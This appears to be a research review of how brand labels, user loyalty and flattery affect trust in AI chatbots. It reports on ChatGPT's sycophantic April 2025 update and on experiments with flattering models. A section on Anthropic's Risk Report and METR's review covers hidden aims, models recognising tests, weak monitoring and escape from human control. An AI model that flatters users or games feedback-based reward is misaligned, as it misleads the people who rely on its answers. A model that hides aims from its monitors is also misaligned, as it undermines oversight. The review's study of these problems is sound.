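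DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, ran similar three-round debates and found that the chatbot's description did affect how persuasive it was. Each of the 2,144 American participants held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and ChatGPT tried to change their minds. Beforehand, some read that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others read the same warning along with facts about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

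Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86 points, 28 percent less. The stronger warning also reduced the share of people who changed their minds completely from 34 to 22 percent. A general warning that AI systems can be biased made almost no difference.

One reason for the contrast may be that a warning about political slant gives people grounds to doubt what ChatGPT says about taxes or immigration, while a Chinese company has no obvious motive to persuade Americans that social media is harmless. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about their topics and also suggest that Americans may feel more hostility towards the other party than towards China.

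The two results may also conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues used an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a chosen limit. Their limit was 0.28 standard deviations, which is about five points on the 100-point scale, or half the average change. The 28 percent reduction that DiGiuseppe and Robison found would have been about three points. The test of people's survey answers therefore makes it unlikely that the Chinese label halved the chatbot's persuasiveness, but it doesn't exclude an effect as large as that. The transcripts, which showed practically no difference, are better evidence that the label had little effect.

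### Why trust and persuasion can differ

A user who rates a chatbot's intelligence has to sum up a mixed experience in one number, and a description of the chatbot can influence which number she picks. If she rates its integrity before using it, she has only the description to judge by. But in a debate she can read the arguments on the screen and judge them regardless of who made the chatbot.

That only works for arguments the café owner can check. If a chatbot she distrusts tells her that her budget covers ten months of rent, she can count the months. But if it says most cafés in her district close within two years, she has to decide whether to believe it, and the chatbot's reputation should matter more. So a label should affect persuasion most when a chatbot relies on facts people can't check. None of these experiments tested this directly.

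In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people became more careful when they distrusted the source, which doesn't always happen. Participants who had read the stronger warning wrote longer messages and argued more. They also rated ChatGPT as 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive, and in this case it did persuade them less.

Distrust offers only limited protection, though. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 people check news headlines with chatbots that drew on either left-leaning or right-leaning news sites and took on a matching political outlook. Chatbots from the opposite political side still changed how far people trusted the headlines, as did fact-checks that were wrong or inconclusive. The chatbots differed in their answers as well as their apparent politics, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the political label. But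 it suggests that a user who calls a chatbot biased may still accept much of what it tells her.

### Tests with real brand names

The experiments by Liu and by Morabito do not show what happens when people see the names of rival products they already know. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) came closer to testing this in *@Grok Is This True?*. They studied fact-checks by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and by Perplexity, an AI search service. Both have accounts on the social network X that reply to users' questions.

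In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, fact-checks from both chatbots changed the accuracy of people's beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks do.

 When people knew that a fact-check came from Grok, Democrats and Republicans responded to it differently. Perplexity's name had no such effect.

Accuracy is an unlikely explanation. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's account agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity's 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64 percent of the time. Grok's political associations are a more plausible explanation, since people who asked it for fact-checks on X were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true for Perplexity.

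This experiment compared named answers with unnamed ones. A full label swap would also have shown Grok's answers under Perplexity's name and vice versa. Such experiments with real AI brands and human raters appear to be very rare. Researchers can run label swaps with language models as the raters, but the results can't show how people react.

None of these experiments measured how attached people already were to an AI product. The closest measures were of attachment to a country or a party. Liu and colleagues measured collective narcissism, a defensive belief in the greatness of one's own nation. People who scored high on it were harder to persuade in general, but the Chinese label didn't affect them any more than it affected others. DiGiuseppe and Robison likewise found no significant difference between strong and weak partisans in how much the warnings reduced persuasion. By contrast, the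 Italian beer drinkers' favourite brands gained most from a visible label. But someone who is proud of their country may not care which chatbot they use, so we can't infer much from either result about a person who has relied on the same one for two years.

To study loyal users, researchers would need to ask regular users of two rival chatbots how attached they are, then show them answers with known errors, swapping which chatbot's name appears on each answer. If loyalty distorts judgments of honesty, users should overlook more errors under their own chatbot's name than under the rival's, and the gap should be widest among the most attached users.

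## Surveys of trust in AI companies and practitioners' informal tests

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but several surveys have asked people which assistants they use and what they think of them. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. Zou recruited them through Prolific in June 2026 and weighted their answers to match the ages and education of American AI users. ChatGPT was the main assistant, the one used for most tasks, for 58 percent of them, followed by Google's Gemini for 25 percent, Anthropic's Claude for 7 percent and Microsoft's Copilot for 4 percent.

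Participants also ranked the providers by trustworthiness. Zou's main interest is privacy, so trust here mostly means confidence that a company will handle personal information responsibly. Someone can trust Google with their data and still think Gemini gets facts wrong, so the rankings are only indirect evidence about perceived honesty.

People were more likely to trust products they used. Among Claude's users, 76 percent placed it in their top three, compared with 41 percent of people who had heard of it but didn't use it. For ChatGPT, the figures were 78 and 54 percent. The chart's caption describes first choices instead of top-three rankings, so the exact measure is uncertain. Zou concludes that smaller companies have to earn trust through use, whereas ChatGPT and Gemini get much of theirs from their famous names. That fits the finding that 60 percent of non-users put Gemini in their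 top three, but it fits less well with the 24-point gap between ChatGPT's users and non-users.

The gaps could reflect loyalty, or users could have learned something that non-users don't know. Most users probably don't have such knowledge about privacy. About 60 percent of the participants did not know whether their assistant's maker trains its models on their conversations, one of the most basic facts about how it handles their data. The Google users who tried Bing for two weeks also raised their opinion of its privacy without any obvious evidence.

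### Whether use or trust comes first

A gap between users and non-users can appear even if using a product changes nobody's mind. Suppose that half of 1,000 people trust an assistant before they try it, and that 40 percent of the people who trust it adopt it, compared with 10 percent of the rest. It then has 250 users, and 200 of them (80 percent) trust it. Among the 750 non-users, 300 (40 percent) trust it. The gap is 40 points, a little more than Claude's, and it comes entirely from who chose to use the product.

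Zou acknowledges that a single survey can't show whether use raises trust or trusting people choose the product, but writes without qualification in the abstract that trust is "earned through use". To separate the two, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they adopt an assistant, or randomly assign assistants. Allcott and colleagues came close to random assignment when they offered randomly chosen Google users money to try Bing, and use did raise ratings. Both processes probably occur with chatbots, and they can reinforce each other. A user who picks an assistant because she trusts it a little may trust it more after a year, and then be less inclined to try another.

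People who quit a product also widen the gap between users and non-users. Zou measured use over the past month, so some of the "non-users" may have tried the product, disliked it and stopped.

### How market share can create a ranking

Loyalty can also distort a ranking of the products, even if every product's users are equally loyal. If three assistants are equally honest, but everyone rates their own 8 out of 10 for honesty and the others 6, the assistant with the most users will get the highest average rating.

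| Who is rating | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's users (58%) | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| B's users (25%) | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| C's users (5%) | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Users of other assistants (12%) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average over everyone | 7.16 | 6.50 | 6.10 |

A's average is 0.58 × 8 + 0.42 × 6 = 7.16. Each product's average is 6 plus twice its market share, so ranking the assistants by these scores just ranks them by popularity. A bigger sample wouldn't help, because it would give the same averages with smaller margins of error and make the ranking look more reliable.

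Comparing scores within each group of users does help. A's users put A 2 points ahead of B, and B's users put B 2 points ahead of A. If both groups count equally, the two leads cancel out, which is the right answer. If A really deserves half a point more from everybody, its own users put it 2.5 points ahead, while B's users put B only 1.5 points ahead. Half the difference between the two leads is 0.5, A's true advantage.

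The method fails when one product's users are more devoted than the others'. If A's users gave it 9 instead of 8, and the products were still equally honest, the same calculation would give A an undeserved half point. A researcher could avoid this by asking only the 12 percent who use none of the three products, since they have no favourite among them. But these people also know the least about the products, and may misjudge them as badly as Google users misjudged Bing.

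### Satisfaction among people who stayed

A simpler way to remove the effect of market share is to have people rate only the assistants they use. In the invented example, all three would then score 8. Awan, Munaf and Noor did this in a survey, *Beyond Benchmarks* (March 2026). They recruited participants in late 2025 through technology forums on Reddit and through professional networks, and most of the analysis covers 237 people. Four in five used AI chat daily, and 82 percent used two or more assistants.

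On a five-point scale of overall satisfaction, Claude averaged 3.80, ChatGPT and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek both averaged 3.78, and Gemini averaged 3.51. Meta's Llama came last with 2.95, but only 21 people rated it. Awan and colleagues take the near-tie at the top as a sign that people see little difference in quality between the leading products.

Another explanation, which they partly acknowledge, is that people tend to drop assistants they dislike, so three products of different quality could all score about 3.8 among their remaining users.

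YouGov polling suggests that the effect can be very large. According to TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT*, YouGov collected satisfaction scores from British users between March and July 2026. ChatGPT scored 63.7 points higher among current users than among former ones, and Grok scored 62.4 points higher (57.7 compared with −4.7). When current and former users were combined, Claude ranked first with 56.2 and Grok ranked near the bottom. Yet Grok's score among its current users alone was slightly higher than Claude's combined score.

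In Awan's survey, people who started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16, while those who came to it after another assistant rated it 2.82. Awan and colleagues suggest that people get used to their first assistant and judge others against it. If so, the 1.34-point gap would be some of the best evidence of loyalty in any of these surveys.

But only 12 of the 139 people who rated ChatGPT had switched to it from a different main assistant, so most of the 39 latecomers probably kept another product as their main one and used ChatGPT for occasional tasks. They may have reasonably given it a low score because they compared it with a product they liked better. We can't tell from the survey whether the people who started with ChatGPT rated it too generously or were well suited to it.

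Satisfaction also covers much more than honesty. When Awan and colleagues asked people what frustrated them most about AI chat, 38 of 170 replies concerned made-up facts or citations, and only five concerned sycophancy. Flattery may be rarer than false facts, but it's also harder for the recipient to notice, and some people who notice it won't mind.

### People who know both products

Zou tried to avoid these problems by comparing two providers at a time. Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59 percent put Claude higher. Claude also ranked above Gemini, by 66 percent to 34, and ChatGPT ranked above Gemini by 60 percent to 40. Claude had far fewer users than the other two, so market share can't have created this ranking the way it does in the invented example.

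Selection could still have affected these comparisons. Most people meet ChatGPT first, so someone who also knows Claude has often looked for an alternative, perhaps because ChatGPT disappointed them. Zou sometimes describes the comparisons as covering people who had used both products and sometimes as covering people who had ranked both, but these can't be the same group. At least 63 percent of the participants, about 1,260 people, must have used both ChatGPT and Gemini in the past month, but only 1,081 ranked both. If people left the providers they trusted least out of their rankings, a user who strongly distrusted Claude wouldn't have counted against it, and the same goes for the other providers.

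In *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China between February and April 2025, all of whom had recently used at least one Chinese AI product and one foreign one. Every participant rated both DeepSeek and ChatGPT, and the study compared each person's two ratings, so it doesn't matter that some people give high marks to everything.

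Huang and colleagues measured two kinds of trust on five-point scales. Cognitive trust covered whether the assistant is competent and reliable. Affective trust covered whether it understands the user's needs and whether the user would share feelings and ideas with it. DeepSeek led by only 0.08 points on cognitive trust (3.58 to 3.50) but by 0.26 on affective trust (3.44 to 3.18). Liu found a similar split in an experiment where Americans rated a supposedly Chinese chatbot as less benevolent and less honest than an American one, but equally competent.

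Both of DeepSeek's leads depended on how much people trusted the Chinese government's handling of AI:

| Trust in government | Cognitive: DeepSeek | Cognitive: ChatGPT | Affective: DeepSeek | Affective: ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.36 | 3.38 | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| High | 3.81 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.25 |

Attachment to a country's institutions seems to carry over to its chatbots, affecting how warm they seem more than how competent they seem. Huang and colleagues also argue that people who trust the government see a domestic model's content restrictions as protection. That's possible, but they don't report asking participants about content restrictions.

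The products also differed in ways unrelated to loyalty. ChatGPT isn't officially available in mainland China, so people had to reach it through a VPN or a copy of the service, which probably made it seem less dependable. DeepSeek may also write more natural Chinese. Neither difference explains why the gap grew with trust in government, unless people who trusted the government also used the products differently.

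### Testing with a few favourite prompts

Even many developers and AI researchers test a new model by giving it a few favourite prompts and seeing how the answers feel, a practice known as vibe testing. In one published example, a reviewer asked two models to explain an idea to a non-technical audience in terms of cooking, then judged which answer was clearer and more intuitive.

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers about "vibe testing", the informal testing of AI models. Nearly all were AI specialists or other technical workers, and 82 percent had tested models this way, mostly by trying tasks from their own work and comparing answers side by side. When asked how they judged the answers, 92 percent chose correctness, 59 percent clarity and 41 percent how well the answer fitted into their work. The volunteers came from social media,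 so these percentages probably overstate how common the practice is among technical workers in general. Itzhak and colleagues also used vibe testing themselves to choose the two language models that helped with part of their analysis.

Someone who compares two chatbots in neighbouring browser tabs can see both names, so the names could influence their judgment. This is more likely when they try only a few prompts. Suppose one model gives false answers to 10 percent of a developer's questions and another to 20 percent. If she tries five prompts on each and spots every error, the two models will tie about 34 percent of the time, and the worse model will give fewer false answers about 17 percent of the time. So roughly half of such tests will give her no reason to prefer the better model. When there's a tie, she may go by style or by what she already thinks of the company. In the beer experiments,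 too, labels seemed to matter most when the drinks were nearly alike.

Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons from blogs, forums, news sites and YouTube. Trustworthiness and safety was one of eleven recurring aspects of the tests, alongside tone, clarity and whether the model seemed human, so a tester's overall verdict can easily mix a judgment of safety with a liking for the model's manner.

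### Reddit opinion around model releases

Verdicts like these spread through forums, especially when a company releases a new model. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit communities about AI products, dated October 2022 to December 2025. They used a language model to classify posts that mentioned a single AI system as positive, neutral or negative, and compared posts from before and after each release.

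38 percent of the posts were negative and 20 percent positive, so even people who care enough about a product to join a forum about it often complain. The share of posts about OpenAI that were negative rose from 27 to 46 percent between late 2022 and late 2025. For Anthropic, it fell from 49 to 27 percent between late 2023 and late 2025.

The reasons behind the changes were often remote from the quality of the models' answers. After DeepSeek released its R1 model, the share of negative posts rose by 16 percentage points, the largest rise for any release. The number of posts had grown from 119 to 2,253, and many of the new users were complaining about errors and downtime. A reader who took the forum's mood as an informal safety assessment would have marked R1 down largely for its overloaded servers. (Some posters did object to censorship of political topics, which is more relevant to honesty.)

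When OpenAI released GPT-4o, posts about unmet expectations rose by 19 points, mainly because the company had demonstrated voice and video features that most people couldn't use yet. Claude 4 was received most favourably, with negative posts down by 10.5 points, but its release coincided with the general launch of Claude Code, a programming tool. In samples of posts about the changing topics, mentions of that tool rose from 13 to 64 in 100. Grok 3 drew more positive and more negative posts, many of them about Elon Musk.

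Loyalty doesn't always make people kinder to a company. GPT-5 had one of the worst receptions, with negative posts up by about 10 points, partly because it replaced GPT-4o. Some users were so attached to GPT-4o that they later campaigned for its return under the hashtag #keep4o.

None of these studies measured loyalty directly. Rahimzadeh and colleagues counted posts and did not follow individual people, so the better mood around Anthropic could mean that critics changed their minds, or that enthusiasts arrived while critics left. Itzhak's survey had no questions about attachment to a company. Developers in Awan's survey rated Claude 4.07 and ChatGPT 3.73, but only 14 of them rated Claude, and the survey didn't ask how attached they were to it. No study seems to have measured practitioners' loyalty and then checked whether it changes their verdicts. The idea that loyalty distorts their informal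 tests is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, from experiments with other people and other products. Practitioners might be less prone to the bias because they switch models often, or more prone because they have built their work around one model.

### The case for informal tests

Practitioners have good reasons not to rely on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that companies use to compare models. In Itzhak's survey, 86 percent of respondents had used a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. They most often thought benchmarks missed how well a model suits their style and way of working. A developer's own prompts cover exactly the tasks she needs done. If she has never published them, they are also unlikely to be in the model's training data.

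Itzhak and colleagues tested how much this kind of tailoring matters. They used 200 standard programming problems and four imaginary programmers, ranging from a beginner to an advanced user. A language model rewrote the problems to suit each programmer, and other models judged the answers from that programmer's point of view. For the beginner, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 beat the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3 percent of comparisons on the original problems and 77 percent on the tailored ones. For the advanced user, its share of wins fell from 91 to 58 percent. Rewording the problems without tailoring them made little difference, so the tailoring caused the change.

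No real beginners took part, and two of the three models that usually judged the contest were also the contestants. Even so, the results show how two honest testers can reach opposite verdicts even when neither is loyal to a product.

Informal tests can also reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, some of its expert testers felt that something was off about the update, although the company's formal tests looked good. Such an impression is a good reason to look further, even when it comes from a biased developer.

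### Evidence that users can't see

No amount of chatting with a model can answer some questions about its safety. One that worries AI companies is whether the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low. Its evidence includes how the company trained its models, what it found when it tested them for hidden aims, and how it monitors them when its own staff use them. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm more likely to come from use inside the company, which customers never see, than from customers' own use.

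Anthropic also discusses misalignment that appears only in particular situations. A developer's five prompts would reveal it only if one of them happened to create such a situation. Everyday use may be more informative than formal testing in one respect, because an ordinary request looks less like a test, and Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, reviewed this part of the report in October. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from Anthropic's internal version. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or good training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".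 After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summed up the review in a heading, writing that METR questions the methodology "But Affirms Risk is Low".

The reason today's models pose little risk matters a great deal for the next model. If they are safe because their aims are sound, a more capable successor trained the same way might be safe too, but if they are safe because they can't do much damage, greater capability removes that protection. Users can't tell which explanation is true by chatting, even after years of good experience with Claude or any other chatbot, because the model would be polite, helpful and harmless in both cases.

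Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight", and they relied entirely on a document that Anthropic had written. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review.

About two weeks later, the public saw much less of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while people have to rely on "opaque judgment". Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape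 human control, and that companies may have trained their models to do well on existing tests without making them safer.

Outsiders who can't examine the evidence have to decide how much to trust METR based mostly on its name and record. The café owner is in much the same position with her chatbot. But METR does publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know which conclusions they are taking on trust.

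## Users' approval of the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. On April 28 it began to restore the old version, because the new one flattered users and agreed with them far more. The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, quoted Sam Altman's admission that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying".

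Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was wrong with the update, while the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update, but the testers turned out to be right.

### What OpenAI changed in training

OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good example answers. It then has the model write its own answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, safe, helpful and popular with users.

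The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how several harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. A café owner asks the model about a budget that leaves out rent. The model could candidly point out the omission or flatter her by calling the plan realistic. The candid answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 6 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The flattering answer scores 6 on the main signal and 9 on users' ratings.

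| Weight of the thumbs in the total | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7.70 | 6.45 |
| 30% | 7.40 | 6.90 |
| 45% | 7.10 | 7.35 |

The candid answer still scores higher after the first two increases in weight, but after the third the flattering answer scores higher, and training then pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI doesn't give the weights of its real signals, so outsiders can't tell how close earlier versions were to such a point.

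Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favour flattering answers because people usually click soon after reading. The café owner has no reason to click thumbs-down until she discovers the missing rent months later, and by then she is unlikely to go back and change her rating. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, attributes the "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to too much attention to "short-term feedback".

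Users can also encourage sycophancy without rewarding agreement itself. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compares models before and after training for a warmer manner, using questions with and without a user's mistaken belief. This training can make models more sycophantic, so a thumbs-up for a kind tone might make a model more likely to agree with false statements.

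### Why the update passed its tests

OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. None of its tests for deciding whether to release a model measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users get a new version while the rest keep the old one. The company compares the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and product usage, and looks at which answers people prefer side by side. The results seemed to show that people liked the update. OpenAI published no figures and doesn't say whether the users knew they had a new version.

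Brand loyalty can't easily explain users' approval of the update, since the old and new versions were both ChatGPT. If users knew they were trying a new version, that might have raised their ratings a little, but the simplest explanation is that they enjoyed the answers.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update that had tested well. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

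This episode doesn't show that expert intuition is generally better than user data. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it doesn't report how often testers had misgivings about the ones that caused no trouble. If they had complained every time, their complaint in April would have meant little. But they were judging their employer's product, and any loyalty should have made them more lenient, so their criticism carries more weight. They also knew OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave and had spent a lot of time with each new version. OpenAI could have followed up on their impression by testing for flattery before the release.

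OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something had gone wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the old version, which took about 24 hours.

Users' approval had hidden the update's sycophancy, but their later feedback helped expose it. This may be because a single flattering answer looks like a fair compliment, whereas people who see the same praise for every idea, or compare their answers with other people's, have better evidence that the praise means nothing.

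OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good.

### How flattery affects trust

OpenAI's account does not establish how much flattery raises ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

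In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read either a reply that approved of their behaviour or one that agreed with the Reddit verdict. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether it supposedly came from a person or an AI system.

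In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after reading approving replies than after reading disapproving ones. All scales ran from 1 to 7 except trust, which ran from 0 to 7.

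| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

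Of the measures in the table, moral trust is the closest to perceived honesty, because its questions include whether the system "is truthful" and "has integrity". The approving replies scored higher even in the imagined conflicts, where they contradicted the Reddit verdict, the only available standard.

The participants probably didn't know which product they were rating. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) quote instructions for the live chat that mention only "the AI model". Some may have recognised ChatGPT's style, but both groups talked to GPT-4o, so recognising it wouldn't explain the difference between them.

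A bigger weakness is that the experiments had no neutral condition, so the results can't separate how much people rewarded approval from how much they punished criticism. The live chat is especially hard to interpret, because the model's verdict was fixed before participants told their stories. Some participants had presumably behaved well and had good reason to distrust a chatbot that condemned them. Cheng and colleagues did try neutral replies, but found that people often read them as approval.

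The experiment that varied the source in effect swapped the labels "human" and "AI" on replies. When people thought a person had written the reply, their moral trust was 1.09 points higher, a larger difference than flattery caused. The label did not significantly affect whether they thought they were in the right. Similarly, labeling a chatbot as Chinese lowered trust in it but did not make it less persuasive. A label and a flattering answer can evidently each raise perceived honesty, so removing one leaves the other's effect in place.

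Participants often described the approving model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Cheng and colleagues report in the preprint that such comments were about equally common for the disapproving model, which suggests that people didn't take approval as a sign of bias.

### Who seems biased

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, asked about bias more directly. In three experiments, 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. In the first, as Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o in four groups. One group used a version instructed to validate their views on gun control, and another used a version that questioned those views. A third discussed gun control with GPT-4o without special instructions, and a fourth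 talked about cats and dogs.

The second experiment used GPT-5 and other topics, such as abortion and immigration. The third also used Claude and Gemini, and separated chatbots that offered facts from those that only agreed or disagreed.

People saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. The disagreeing chatbots could reasonably be called biased, since they were instructed to challenge whatever the person believed, but the agreeable ones were just as one-sided. They would have told both a supporter and an opponent of gun control that their own view was right, but each person saw only their own conversation.

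Neither Hedrih's article nor Iyer's *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (2025) mentions whether participants knew which model they were using. But in the first two experiments, the agreeable and disagreeing chatbots ran on the same model, so any name on the screen would presumably have been the same for both groups.

The conversations also changed people's opinions slightly. According to Iyer, the agreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity. In the third experiment, one-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on attitudes, and validation accounted for people's enjoyment. People who rate a conversation by how much they enjoyed it may therefore be rating the validation and paying little attention to the facts.

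### Evidence that people notice flattery

Public complaints followed the April update, so people don't welcome every kind of flattery. They can also recognise it when researchers ask them to. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale (2026)*, raters scored highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations above less sycophantic ones for sycophancy. If the scores follow a bell curve, the flattering chatbots' average was higher than about 99 percent of the others' scores. But the questionnaire asked about things like uncritical agreement, which may have made raters look for it, and users clicking thumbs-up get no such reminder.

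People who notice flattery don't always dislike it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI (2026)* examines online discussions of ChatGPT. About 9.5 percent expressed serious concerns, for instance that ChatGPT encouraged people to withdraw from friends who were trying to help them. Others described benefits from its validation, including for mental health.

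*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) provides the best evidence that more flattery doesn't always win more approval. Naveed and Fain made four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One had no extra instructions. The "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, the "soft" version to affirm people before raising any doubts, and the "hard" version never to tell them they were wrong.

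In one test, a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. By the end, the objective version answered 81.9 percent of the questions correctly, the default 59.6 percent, the soft version 44.7 percent and the hard version 8.7 percent.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss three topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. The instructions called it only "an AI assistant". On five-point scales, the default got the highest average ratings for satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26), compared with 3.76 and 3.73 for the objective version. The soft and hard versions, which flattered users more, did not differ significantly from the default on either measure.

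People may like some flattery but not too much, or the default may already have flattered them enough to earn whatever approval flattery can bring. Naveed and Fain favour the second explanation because the default agreed with users' stated opinions in 72 to 80 percent of cases on three tests where a neutral model would agree 50 percent of the time. With about 50 people per version, they could also have missed a small difference.

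The low ratings for the objective version don't prove that people dislike accuracy. It was also instructed to be brief and skip unnecessary praise, so participants may have disliked it for seeming curt. The discussion topics had no correct answers, and the accuracy scores came from separate tests, so participants never chose between a correct answer and a wrong one.

The objective version also seemed to make people reconsider their opinions. They became less confident in their opinion in 13.9 percent of discussions with it, compared with 3.6 percent for the default. A person may find that useful but still enjoy the conversation less.

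### From approval to loyalty

These results suggest how flattery could produce loyalty. A model praises the café owner's plan, and she gives the response a thumbs-up. If the company trains on such ratings, the next version praises her more readily. She trusts it more and returns to it more often, as the participants in Cheng's experiments said they would. When she later tries a rival that questions her plan, the rival seems biased, much as the chatbots that disagreed with Rathje's participants seemed to them, and her own chatbot looks even more honest by comparison.

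Once flattery has helped give a user a good opinion of her chatbot, that opinion can affect how she judges answers that contain no flattery. If her chatbot and another one both make a claim about café closures that she can't check, she believes her own because of its name.

Dissatisfied users can strengthen the loop by leaving. Suppose that 600 of a chatbot's 1,000 users like its flattery and 400 don't, and that a quarter of the second group quits each month. Approval rises from 60 percent to 67 percent after one month and 73 percent after two, although nobody has changed their mind. A company that looked only at its current users would conclude that the product was improving.

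Researchers have tested the early steps of this loop better than the later ones. Cheng and colleagues asked people after a single session whether they would use the chatbot again, which is far from showing that they would still prefer it after it stopped deserving their preference. None of these experiments followed people for months to see whether flattery made them loyal or eventually annoyed them.

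ChatGPT continued to flatter users after OpenAI withdrew the April update. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o with its successor GPT-5 in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, using conversations about conspiracies, delusions and similar subjects in which another language model played the user. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per reply as GPT-5, counting sycophancy, encouragement of delusions, escalation and harmful advice together. GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. People who liked being flattered could therefore have kept growing attached to GPT-4o long after April.

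Kirgis and colleagues also found that specified tests can mislead. GPT-4o behaved about twice as badly through the API, the connection that software developers use, as on the website. Most researchers test models through the API because it is cheaper, but most of the public uses the website or the app.

### What hiding the name leaves in place

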